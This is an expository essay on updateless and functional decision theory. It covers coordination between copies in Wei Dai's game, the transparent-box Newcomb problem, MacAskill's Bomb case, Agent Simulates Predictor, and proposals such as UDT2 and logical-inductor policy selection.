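McAllister then tried to derive a winning M from three conditions that do not mention the right answer. M must be certain, predicting exactly one history for each answer. It must be accurate, meaning that the agent receives the payoff it expects. It must also be accurate about tampering, meaning that if someone changed the program's output on one input but not the other, the predicted history would occur.

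Copy 1 can then make four possible assumptions about copy 2:

- **Copy 2 gives the opposite answer.** Copy 1 scores both answers at $10 and settles the tie by saying, for example, A. For its prediction about A to be right, copy 2 must actually say B. But then tampering with copy 1 to make it say B would produce BB, and M predicted BA.
- **Copy 2 gives the same answer.** Copy 1 scores both answers at $0 and again says A. Given that, the conditions make copy 2 expect $10 from B and nothing from A, so it says B. Copy 1 receives $10 when it expected nothing.
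- **Copy 2 says B regardless.** Copy 1 says A, copy 2 says B, and all the predictions are correct.
- **Copy 2 says A regardless.** Copy 1 says B, copy 2 says A, and all the predictions are correct.

The conditions rule out the two suppositions that Dai had considered, and both of the remaining versions of M win the game.

Nesov still objected that M should be a general algorithm for working out what would follow from an output, not something that a programmer selects for a particular game. Nothing in Dai's game would let such an algorithm determine copy 2's answer with certainty. McAllister replied that a builder could choose between the two remaining versions by alphabetical order, but was not optimistic that this would work in general.

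LessWrong's coin example shows that M can meet all three conditions and still cost the agent $10. Suppose M predicts that her other run will choose $10 whatever this run chooses. She then chooses $10 and receives it, as she expected. If only one of her two runs chose $20 instead, she would get nothing, as M predicts. The conditions ensure only that neither run could do better by changing its answer alone. In Dai's game, every pair of definite answers with that property is also a best pair, but in the coin example "always $10" has the property without being a best pair.

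### The tie between the two best policies

UDT1.1 does not specify how to choose between "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2", which both score $10. Two copies of a deterministic program will break the tie in the same way, so each will get $10.

Now suppose that two programmers have separately written UDT1.1 agents, and that each agent breaks ties at random. One agent receives the number 1 and the other receives 2. Each selects one of the two best policies with probability one half:

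| | Agent 2 selects "A on 1, B on 2" | Agent 2 selects "B on 1, A on 2" |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 selects "A on 1, B on 2"** | AB: $10 each | AA: $0 |
| **Agent 1 selects "B on 1, A on 2"** | BB: $0 | BA: $10 each |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so each agent averages $5. Copies without numbers could do as well by tossing coins.

Both agents follow the same decision theory, know the same facts about the game and want the same outcome. Each selects a policy that no other policy beats. They lose money because of a step in their procedures that the theory does not determine. Each expected $10 because, under its M, both agents implement the same mapping. This is true of two copies of a deterministic program, but not of these two agents.

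The agents lose the $5 because their ways of breaking ties don't match, not because their source code differs. If both had taken the alphabetically first of the best policies, they would have received $10 each. Two identical programs would also average $5 if each broke the tie with its own random number generator, whereas identical deterministic programs are guaranteed to break it the same way.

A convention could replace the shared code, but both agents would need to have the same one. McAllister asked what would happen if the labels were ♠ and ♣ instead of 1 and 2, since separately written agents might order these symbols differently. One reader suggested alphabetical order, which puts clubs first. Another pointed out that spades usually come before clubs in bridge and poker. A web search returned 4,090 results for "spades, hearts, diamonds, clubs" and 2,950 for the reverse order.

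Separate agents also have more joint policies to choose from, because they need not have the same policy. A joint policy pays $10 if agent 1's answer to 1 differs from agent 2's answer to 2. Eight of the sixteen joint policies meet this condition, including the one in which agent 1 always says A and agent 2 always says B. Agents with conflicting interests might not even agree on which joint policies are best.

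Dai called the repair straightforward only for agents that already share their source code and preferences. He took the game as a bad sign for the larger project of using the logical connections between agents' choices to derive a good and fair outcome when their preferences differ. In the game, those connections were too weak even for copies with the same preferences.

### What each version can prove

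In the discussion of his post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, Slepnev contrasted UDT1 and UDT1.1 without using a mathematical intuition, describing both as programs that search for proofs about their own behaviour. After observing X, UDT1 looks for provable statements of the form "if all my instances that observe X take this action, I get this utility". UDT1.1 looks for statements of the form "if all my instances use this mapping from observations to actions, I get this utility", then looks up the action for X in the best mapping it has found.

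His example places Alice and Bob in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and may give them the same number or different ones. If both obey, each gets $500. If only one obeys, each gets $100, and if neither does, they get nothing.

Suppose Alice and Bob both run UDT1 and the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1. Her program tries to prove that if everyone told to press button 1 complies, the utility is 500. This is hard to prove because the experimenter may have told Bob to press button 2, and the statement doesn't specify what he does in that case. UDT1.1 instead considers the mapping "press whichever button the experimenter names". If both players use this mapping, both obey, so the program can prove that the utility is 500.

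Another participant objected that UDT1 should have no trouble here unless Alice believes that her obeying makes Bob less likely to obey. Even then, the payoffs make obeying at least as good for her as disobeying. Let *r* be the probability that Bob obeys if Alice does, and *s* the probability that he obeys if she doesn't. Obeying is worth 100 + 400*r* to her and disobeying is worth 100*s*. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, obeying is better unless Bob is certain to do the opposite of what she does, in which case the two are equal. So the example separates the two versions when they rely on proofs, but hardly at all when they rely on probabilities.

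Slepnev accepted that the difference might become less clear with probabilities involved. He preferred proofs because they separate what is known about the theories from what people hope the theories would do. Nobody had formalised mathematical intuition, so nobody could say which problems it would let UDT1 solve.

He also denied that the purpose of UDT1.1 is to choose among equilibria. In another of his games, Alice and Bob get $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, but UDT1 can still solve it because both players make the same observation, so a statement about that observation applies to both. The game in which the experimenter gives instructions has only one equilibrium, but proof-based UDT1 can't reach it.

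### The best joint policy as a Nash equilibrium

The main claim of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* is that an agent can sometimes follow UDT without assuming that the other players do. If all players have the same utility function, any joint policy with the highest expected utility is a Nash equilibrium. A player who switches to another policy only produces a different joint policy, which cannot have higher expected utility, so the player gains nothing by switching. Emmons and colleagues credit this result to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who published it in 1972.

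In this argument, a player compares what happens when she alone changes her policy, as in causal decision theory, so the argument uses no logical counterfactual. Most formulations of UDT are self-referential, since the agent asks what would follow if "this algorithm" behaved in a certain way. Slepnev had long told people that this made UDT unusable in real life, because it required detailed theorems about other people's minds. His alternative was to follow the simplest Nash equilibrium that gives everyone their highest expected utility, and to keep to it however one's beliefs change during the game. The other players can run entirely different programs, as long as they are rational enough to do their part.

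That last condition matters because, as one reader pointed out, a player should not stick to the best joint policy if she knows the others have abandoned it. In Dai's game, an agent who has the number 1 and knows that the other will say A should say B, even if the simplest equilibrium is "A on 1, B on 2". The reader suggested that a player is justified in assuming that the others will follow UDT, which is a weaker claim than saying she doesn't need the assumption. Slepnev agreed with this wording but added that he was very unsure about the whole idea.

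A joint policy can also be a Nash equilibrium without being the best one available. When Emmons and colleagues' two taxis both toss coins, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, yet their average payoff is 1.5 when it could be 2. The word "simplest" in Slepnev's rule selects one equilibrium from several equally good ones, but two agents who measure simplicity differently could still give the same answer in Dai's game and get nothing.

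Slepnev's argument does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma because the players assign different utilities to the same outcome. Each player's favourite outcome is the one in which she defects and the other cooperates, so no joint policy is best for both. Mutual cooperation is also not a Nash equilibrium. To cooperate safely, a player would need to prove that the other won't cheat, whereas players with the same utilities have no incentive to cheat.

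Slepnev regarded the exclusion as a useful check on his idea, but he was troubled that it covers even a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Exact copies can cooperate there if they reason that their choices must match, but that reasoning no longer applies if we assume one player changes her policy alone. He suggested leaving the game to a future theory of bargaining. Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* lists game theory among the areas to which UDT has failed to generalise.

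### Functional decision theory without the repair

Slepnev complained that functional decision theory (FDT) was a return to UDT1, without Dai's repair. The main equation in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper does choose an act for one observation at a time. In Dai's game, copy 1 would intervene on the variable for FDT's output on input 1, and copy 2 on a separate variable for its output on input 2. As in UDT1, the score copy 1 gives each answer then depends on what it assumes about copy 2's variable. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses a policy, which avoids the problem, but they say in a footnote that the difference between the versions matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents.

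*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* rediscovered the problem in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies who are randomly assigned the roles of guard and inmate. If both cooperate, the guard gets 4 and the inmate gets 3. If both defect, the guard gets 0 and the inmate gets −1. If only the guard defects, the guard gets 6 and the inmate gets −5. If only the inmate defects, the guard gets −4 and the inmate gets 5. According to the post, an FDT agent who learns that she is the guard will treat the inmate's output as fixed and defect, and the inmate will do the same. A reader pointed to the footnote, and the post's author agreed that choosing a policy would fix this.

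The example works only if the guard counts the guard's payoff alone. The post assumes that FDT evaluates outcomes updatelessly, but an updateless agent would give equal weight to the possibility that she had been the inmate and her copy the guard, running the same function on the same input. If the inmate cooperates, the guard's cooperation raises the average of their two payoffs from 0.5 to 3.5. If the inmate defects, it raises the average from −0.5 to 0.5. An updateless agent would therefore cooperate even when choosing one act at a time. Dai's game is better evidence for choosing whole policies, because the two copies always receive the same payoff.

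Slepnev also disputed the footnote's claim that the difference matters only with several agents. Soares answered that he knew of no other cases where it matters. He added that much of what he and others had once credited to choosing policies really comes from not updating on observations.

He then received a counterexample with one agent and a predictor. The agent learns whether an unknown digit is 0 or 1, and then chooses 0 or 1. The predictor, who knows her source code but not the digit, estimates the probability *p*₀ that she chooses 1 if the digit is 0, and the probability *p*₁ that she chooses 1 if the digit is 1. Her utility is *p*₀ − 100(*p*₀ − *p*₁)². Always choosing 1 gives her 1, always choosing 0 gives her 0, and choosing differently for the two digits gives her −99 or −100. An agent who considers one digit at a time, and assumes that she would choose 0 after the other, will therefore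 choose 0 and miss the better policy.

Soares conceded that the footnote's claim was wrong and replaced it with a narrower one. He said that choosing policies matters only when success requires something like several instances of an agent coordinating before any of them makes its observation.

Slepnev's own examples fit this description. In one, two people wake up, one in a red room and one in a blue room, and each gets $100 if they press different buttons. In another, one person with amnesia wakes up in one room and then, the next day, in the other. In a third, she wakes up only once, and a predictor works out what she would have pressed in the other room. Pressing button A in the red room and button B in the blue room wins in all three. Soares contrasted such cases with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. He held that an agent can succeed in that problem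 without choosing a whole policy, as long as she does not update on what she sees in the boxes.

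## A predictor that shows its prediction first

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent sees $1,000 in one box and either $1,000,000 or nothing in the other. She then takes both boxes or only the second. The contents of the second box reveal the prediction before she acts.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, credits the case to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who used it to defend causal decision theory. An evidentialist takes one box in the opaque version, but if she can see the contents, her act gives her no further evidence about them. She therefore takes both boxes, as a causal decision theorist does. A good predictor foresees this, so both agents usually find the second box empty.

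### What the predictor predicts

Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if he predicts that she will take it alone. This rule leaves a gap, because what she does may depend on what he shows her. She has four policies:

| Policy | If he fills the box | If he leaves it empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Always take one** | she takes one: he is right | she takes one: he is wrong |
| **Take one only if the million is there** | she takes one: he is right | she takes both: he is right |
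| **Take one only if the million is absent** | she takes both: he is wrong | she takes one: he is wrong |
| **Always take both** | she takes both: he is wrong | she takes both: he is right |

The predictor cannot be right if the agent takes one box only when the million is absent, however well he knows her. If she instead takes one box only when the million is there, either prediction is correct, and the rule doesn't determine which one he makes.

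MacDermott and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a cycle in which the prediction depends on the agent's act and her act depends on the prediction she sees. Standard causal diagrams cannot represent this problem because they must be acyclic. Describing it statistically, without mentioning causes, does not help, because the claim that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers is false of an agent who does the opposite of the prediction she sees.

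Meacham deals with this by excluding agents whose dispositions make correct prediction impossible. For agents who would make either prediction come true, he assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty. MacDermott and colleagues instead change the rule so that the predictor fills the box if and only if he predicts that the agent would take one box *on seeing it full*. This depends on one entry in her policy, which is defined even if she never sees a full box. Her policy now influences the prediction, and the two together determine her act, so there is no cycle. An agent who takes one box only when the million is absent no longer causes a paradox. The predictor correctly foresees that she would take both boxes on seeing the million, so he leaves the box empty, and she takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

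The best policy depends on which entry the predictor uses. If it predicted what she would do on seeing the box *empty*, that same policy would be the best of the four. A perfect predictor would fill the box, and she would take both boxes for $1,001,000.

The predictor may learn the agent's policy by reading or running her program, but under either rule the program affects her payoff only through the policy. A predictor could also respond to the program itself. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who offers bad options to agents because they use FDT, and great ones to agents who use CDT. Two agents with identical policies would then fare differently, and neither could change this by choosing another policy.

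### What the policies pay

With MacDermott and colleagues' rule and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the four policies have these average payoffs:

| Policy | Million present | Million absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always take one** | 99% × $1,000,000 | 1% × $0 | $990,000 |
| **Take one only if the million is there** | 99% × $1,000,000 | 1% × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| **Take one only if the million is absent** | 1% × $1,001,000 | 99% × $0 | $10,010 |
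| **Always take both** | 1% × $1,001,000 | 99% × $1,000 | $11,000 |

CDT and EDT agents always take both and average $11,000. The best policy averages $990,010. It beats "always take one" by $10 because the agent collects the $1,000 in the rare cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty.

In MacDermott and colleagues' taxonomy, all three updateful theories recommend taking both boxes on seeing the million, and all three updateless theories recommend taking only one. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, whether a theory updates made no difference, but the choice between a physical and a logical model did. Here the two models are the same, because the prediction depends on the agent's policy in both.

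The table also supports Soares's view that an agent can succeed here without choosing a whole policy. Taking only one box when she sees a full box raises her average by at least about $979,000, whatever she would do if it were empty. She can therefore choose that part of her policy on its own, which the copies in Dai's game could not do.

She does have to stop updating, however. Suppose she compares all four policies but first treats the million in front of her as settled. The two policies that take one box when the box is full are then worth $1,000,000 each, and the other two are worth $1,001,000 each. She therefore takes both boxes, as she would if she compared acts. Conditioning on the full box removes the difference between the policies in how often they lead to a full box. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct any reasonable problem in which choosing a policy while conditioning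 on what one sees differs from choosing an act, so they call the idea "updatelessness" rather than "policy selection".

### Acting as one would have committed to act

An older argument supports the same advice. If a CDT or EDT agent could commit, before the prediction, to taking one box if she sees the million, she would do so, because it would raise her average payoff from $11,000 to $990,010. An agent who acts as she would have committed to act gets the same money without having to commit. The philosopher David Gauthier developed proposals of this kind in the 1980s and 1990s. Schwarz places Meacham's theory and FDT in the same family, along with Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory".

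Meacham's paper is about whether an inability to bind oneself excuses a decision theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that if a theory leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the fault lies in the situation and not in the theory. Meacham applies this principle to the transparent boxes. An evidentialist who can bind herself will do so before she sees the boxes, so the principle excuses EDT when an evidentialist who cannot bind herself ends up poor. It does not excuse causal decision theory if the predictor made his prediction before the agent was born. Binding herself now would not cause him to have predicted anything else, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes even when she can bind herself.

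Meacham rejects the principle and considers a theory that never leaves an agent wishing she had bound herself. The theory evaluates complete strategies, which give an act for every decision problem, using the agent's initial credences. These are the degrees of belief she ought to have with no evidence. Barnett objects that it is hard to say what those credences should be or why they should guide a choice now. The theory's advice also depends on these credences. In a variant Meacham describes, the agent's initial credences already reflect what is in the boxes. She has then never been in a position to expect one-boxing to make her rich, so even an evidentialist who can bind herself takes both boxes.

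Barnett also tests the principle that, if it is rational to commit to something, it is rational to act as though one had. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. She gets a $100 discount if she preregistered last year, but she can't remember whether she did and assigns probability *p* to having done so. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. The expected value of joining now is 50*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 100*p* − 50, so she should join only if *p* is at least one half. If she probably didn't preregister, joining is a mistake even though it was part of the best plan.

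The transparent boxes are different because the predictor responds to what she would do, whether or not she made a commitment. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* recommends describing the reason for taking one box as something like cooperation with one's past self. On this account, the practical advice stays the same but no longer requires a new decision theory.

### Where a policy is

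Barnett's own proposal, policy-based causal decision theory, keeps ordinary causation and changes what the agent intervenes on. An act *a* has the expected utility

EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*o* ∣ do(POLICY = π*ₐ*)) U(*o*),

where the sum runs over outcomes *o*, Cr is the agent's credence, and π*ₐ* is the proposition that she is the kind of agent who does *a* in this problem. This is a form of updateless CDT. To save the gym case, Barnett counts two policies as different only if they differ on the act she is now deciding.

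The formula leaves open how the agent should treat her observations. Barnett gives the example of a benefactor who flips a coin. On tails he asks for $5, and on heads he pays $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. If the agent treats that result as fixed, paying loses $5. If she doesn't, paying has an expected value of half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5, or $499,997.50. Barnett says that she should ignore whatever she observed after her policy came into existence, and so should pay.

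Barnett admits he has no compelling argument for this in the benefactor's case, and supports it with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case instead. A traveller stranded in the desert promises a stranger a reward for driving her home, but cannot lie convincingly. A CDT or EDT agent would see no reason to pay once she was home. The stranger can tell, and leaves her in the desert. An agent who ignores that she is already home would pay, so the stranger rescues her.

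For a theory of this kind, a policy must be a physical thing with a place in the causal order. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state fixed everyone's policy, but nobody would say that an agent controls that state. Barnett therefore identifies the policy with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an AI, that is its original source code, which could be a file or pseudocode on a napkin. For a human, it is some collection of neurons.

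This has the strange consequence that Barnett's theory can advise twins differently depending on where their shared algorithm came from. Suppose a professor writes a precise algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students each build an agent that runs it. The writing on the whiteboard is then the policy of both agents, so each can treat her choice as causing the other's, and they cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to produce the same algorithm. Each agent's policy now begins with her own designer and neither causes the other, so Barnett's theory gives different advice. FDT gives both pairs the same advice in the same game, because its advice depends only on what the agents compute.

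The same question arises for the boxes. The predictor's evidence has to come from the policy or from something the policy caused. If he worked from earlier facts, such as the agent's genes, then intervening on the policy does not change his prediction, and she should take both boxes. Barnett concedes that the line between a part of the policy and a mere influence on it looks "worryingly arbitrary".

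### An agent who may be the simulation

Some causal decision theorists can reach one-boxing without mentioning policies at all. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, she may be the simulation, and in that case her act does cause him to fill the box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with the opaque version and an agent who gives each possibility a probability of one half. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is not, so it is better on average by

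0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

If the predictor is less accurate, she has to work out how likely she is to be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor who is right 75% of the time as tossing a coin. On heads he fills the box at random, and on tails he simulates her and fills it if the simulation takes one box. On one view, she should give heads and tails equal probability, which makes the probability that she is the simulation one quarter. On another, she should weight each position by the expected number of copies of her in it, which makes the probability one third. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff on both views, by $249,250 on the first and about $332,667 on the second.

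Cooper and colleagues show that this method extends to cases where the other parts of the world depend smoothly enough on the agent's policy. In these cases, the policy with the highest expected utility in advance is always compatible with CDT, given suitable beliefs about where the agent is. Where a small change in the policy can make the response jump, no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always make the policy with the highest expected utility compatible with CDT.

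A policy is compatible if an agent who expects to follow it has no reason to depart from it. Bad policies can also be compatible. In one example, a variant of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, three policies are compatible: never cooperating, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. The 0.88 policy is the best available and the 0.36 policy is the worst.

Their main setting leaves out differing observations, which are essential to the transparent-box problem, but the reasoning still applies if the predictor shows his simulation a full box. An agent who expects to take both boxes when she sees a full one should hardly ever see a full one outside the simulation. When she does see one, she should conclude that she is almost certainly the simulation, and that taking one box will cause the real box to be full. So she cannot consistently plan to take both. But this assumes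 that a simulation would care about money that only the real agent can spend.

### Money in plain view

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, thinks the agent should take both boxes. His main complaint is that FDT evaluates each option by what would happen if *FDT recommended* it, rather than by what would happen if the agent chose it, as CDT does. If FDT had recommended taking both boxes, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty. FDT therefore values two-boxing at around $1,000, even though the agent can see a million dollars and could take it along with the $1,000.

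Schwarz is right that FDT ignores the visible million, but it does so because it is updateless, not because of the supposition about FDT. He asks why the agent could not instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is at least logically possible. Barnett's theory uses exactly that supposition, and it ignores the million too. Updateful FDT keeps the supposition about an algorithm's output but conditions on what the agent sees, and it recommends taking both boxes. Schwarz's objection is therefore to updatelessness, and it applies equally to Meacham, Barnett and anyone else who judges the act from a standpoint before the observation.

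In another of Schwarz's cases, the recommendation does depend on what the agent supposes. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children. If he supposed only that *he* was the kind of person who remains childless, his father's choice would stay the same and he could live happily. A reader replied that the story is inconsistent, since the first ancestor to face the choice had no such reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he meant the father's choice to be likely, not certain, to match the son's.

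Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers end up with more money. Schwarz replies that this depends on which agents are compared. Among agents looking at a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, but among all the agents the predictor examines, those who would take only one box do far better. Schwarz accepts the second comparison as a fact about populations, but prefers to ask which theory does better across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. He concedes that he cannot prove this is the better test.

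### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the agent would take Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

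According to MacAskill, FDT recommends that she take Left and burn, because if her algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. He thinks taking Left violates a principle that any plausible theory must satisfy, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the outcome of every available act should choose the act with the best outcome.

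As one reader pointed out, the story does not say what the simulation saw. This is the gap that the transparent boxes had, and it matters just as much:

- **The simulation saw no bomb.** The best policy is to take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one. The predictor then almost always leaves Left empty. An agent who does see a bomb has run into the one-in-a-trillion-trillion error, and an updateless theory tells her to pay the $100.
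- **The simulation saw a bomb.** An agent who would take Right on seeing a bomb will almost always find one, and pay $100. An agent who would take Left almost never finds one, and pays nothing. Left is the better policy unless the agent would value avoiding that death at more than $10²⁶.

So FDT gives the verdict that MacAskill finds absurd only on the reading where the predictor tests her response to the bomb.

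On that reading, FDT's defenders reply that the scene with the bomb may exist only in the predictor's model. A reader of Schwarz's post passed on a similar argument about blackmail. On this argument, the person in the story could be a hypothetical version of the agent, imagined by the blackmailer, and her decision determines whether any such blackmail ever happens. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

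That is a good answer if the predictor only reasons *about* the agent, because then nobody but the real agent ever sees a bomb. It is weaker if the predictor simulates her, because a perfect simulation would be just as sure that it was real, for the same reasons, and it would be wrong. If the real agent has evidence that the simulation lacked, the two received different inputs, and she can have a policy of taking Left without that evidence and Right with it.

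Even so, uncertainty about being the simulation doesn't settle this case as it settled the transparent boxes. If the agent expects to take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, so she is equally likely to be either. Taking Left would then have a 50% chance of killing her and could gain her at most $100, so she sticks to Right. If she expects to take Left, the real agent will very rarely see a bomb. Since she sees one, she is almost certainly the simulation, and she sticks to Left. Both policies pass the test of compatibility with CDT, and only comparing them in advance favours Left.

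Demski defends that comparison in the comments on MacAskill's post. He argues that a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it. In the Bomb case, the story of the predictor does this, and it gives the probabilities for judging a policy. MacAskill had objected that judging by earlier beliefs would make someone choose an avocado sandwich even after learning that she prefers hummus. Demski replied that the best policy by those earlier beliefs is to choose whichever sandwich she turns out to like. An updateless agent still responds to evidence, and her choices differ from an ordinary agent's only where something else in the problem depends on how she would respond.

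MacAskill prefers to evaluate acts and agents separately. On his view, the right act can be the one with the best effects now, even if the right kind of person to be would not do it. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue about which procedure is best to run, while CDT and EDT are standards for acts, so the theories are not really rivals.

Two of his readers came close to the same position from the other side. One noted that an updateless agent cares about the world as a whole, whereas a person may care only about herself, the one now looking at the bomb. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left kills her, so she should take Right. The other objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first agreed but said that the person in the problem had not done so, and the second accepted that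 taking Right would then be rational.

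## A predictor weaker than the agent it predicts

In the transparent-box problem, the predictor understood the agent better than she understood him. Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, Agent Simulates Predictor, that reverses this. The second box is opaque again, and the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. She has his program and enough time to run it to the end, while he can only reason briefly about how hers works.

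Suppose the agent uses her extra power in the obvious way:

1. She runs the predictor's program, learns what he predicted, and so knows what is in the box.
2. With the contents settled, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. She takes both, whichever prediction she found.
3. The predictor cannot repeat her whole calculation, but he can see that her program will compute his prediction and then take both boxes regardless. He predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
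4. She finds that the box is empty, takes both, and gets $1,000.

She has in effect made the opaque box transparent by calculating the prediction. Ignoring observations does not help her, because she hasn't made any. UDT1.1 scores every policy before it reads its input, but if it derives the prediction while scoring, it too will conclude that one-boxing yields nothing.

### The same failure with proofs

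*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal model, which it credits to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. She looks first for a proof that one of her acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, $1,000, and finally $0, and performs the first act she finds such a proof for. The predictor considers only proofs up to a fixed length, but he uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which imply that Peano arithmetic proves nothing false.

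If the predictor fills the box, the agent can turn a record of his calculation into a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If he leaves it empty, the best result she can prove is that taking both yields $1,000. The predictor finds a short proof in set theory that she takes both boxes in either case, so he leaves the box empty.

The post also swaps the two searches, so that the agent looks for set-theory proofs up to a fixed length and the predictor looks for arithmetic proofs of any length. The agent can prove that she takes one box if and only if the predictor proves that she does, and therefore that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. She takes one box and the predictor fills it, although her rule for choosing has not changed.

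One reader suggested that two-boxing might be correct in the failing version, because the agent cannot prove from her axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and so has no proof that he is reliable. The reader still found it worrying that she proves one-boxing would yield $0 and never proves that it would yield $1,000,000.

### Two programs with one policy and different payoffs

The agent has nothing to observe, so she has only two deterministic policies, taking one box and taking both. A one-line program that takes one box is simple enough for the weak predictor to predict, and it earns $1,000,000. The best policy is therefore available, but the deliberating agent misses it because she computes the prediction before she settles on an answer.

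A 2010 variant by Wei Dai, which he later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, makes the role of timing explicit. The predictor simulates the agent exactly for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing if and only if the simulation chooses one box within that time. The real agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps.

| Program | Act | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box at once** | one box | $1,000,000 |
| **Thinks for 10¹⁰¹ steps, then takes one box** | one box | $0 |
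| **Takes both boxes at once** | both | $1,000 |
| **Thinks for 10¹⁰¹ steps, then takes both boxes** | both | $1,000 |

The first two programs have the same policy, but one earns a million dollars more. Including the time of the answer in the policy would distinguish them, but this fix would not work in Dai's other variant, where the agent chooses one of a million boxes. The predictor spends 10¹⁰⁰ steps, using any shortcuts he can find, and puts $1 million in every box except the one he expects her to choose. Two programs could choose the same box after the same number of steps, yet only one might be too convoluted for him to predict.

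Dai offered these cases in reply to Vladimir Nesov, who wanted to describe an agent's environment as a function of her strategy rather than her source code. Dai concluded that this is impossible in general, because many properties of a computation besides its output can affect the environment.

One response is to exclude such problems as unfair. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport 2025) assumes that an agent's payoff depends only on her effective behaviour. She may lose payoff for walking east, but not for being written in C++ or for the details of how she thinks. Dai's variants violate this assumption. But any real predictor has limited time, and will fail to foresee some agents because they take too long to decide. A fairness condition that excludes such failures would exclude most predictors that an agent could actually meet.

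### Choosing a program and when to stop

Dai responded in 2011 with UDT2, which was meant to solve a Prisoner's Dilemma between two UDT1 agents, A and B, where A must decide within 10¹⁰⁰ steps and B has vastly more. While B evaluates its options, it is likely to simulate A by accident and prove what A will do. If it does, B then treats A's action as fixed and defects. Dai called this "unintentional simulation".

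He thought A should instead rewrite itself as a program K. K simulates the original agents and cooperates if and only if both become K within some time limit. B may still find out that A became K, but then it can also prove that K will defect unless B becomes K in time. With Hofstadter's payoffs, B gets 3 by becoming K and at most 1 otherwise.

UDT2 therefore changes the agent's options to programs she could become, and it takes into account the consequences of the time she spends before becoming one. Dai suggested running the "mathematical intuition" continuously and interrupting it at intervals. At each interruption, the agent asks what would follow if her source code S, given the input X, became each program T at that moment. She then runs the best T. One candidate T lets the intuition run for another period and then repeats the comparison.

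Dai believed that UDT2 also solves Agent Simulates Predictor, but he left out the details. Presumably the agent compares two options at an early interruption, before she has computed the prediction. If she becomes the one-line program that takes one box, the predictor can easily foresee it, and she expects $1,000,000. If she keeps thinking, she will take both boxes and get $1,000. She therefore stops thinking and becomes the one-line program.

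This works only if her mathematical intuition is already good enough for her to foresee where more thinking would lead. Dai did not know how to state the theory precisely, and when he reposted the proposal, he said he was no longer very happy with it.

### Deciding early how to use later beliefs

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) gives a formal version. It uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities as it runs. The inductor works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities.

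Let B*ₙ* be the inductor's beliefs after *n* rounds, when the agent must act. Let *m* = *f*(*n*) be a much earlier round. If *f* is the base-2 logarithm, for example, an agent who will act at round 1,000,000 has an early bound of about 20. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the inductor to round *m*.
2. List some candidate policies. Each is a program *p* that takes the later beliefs B*ₙ* as its input and returns an act.
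3. Using only the early beliefs, find the policy *p*\* with the highest value of E*ₘ*[*U* ∣ policy = *p*].
4. Run the inductor to round *n* and perform the act *p*\*(B*ₙ*).

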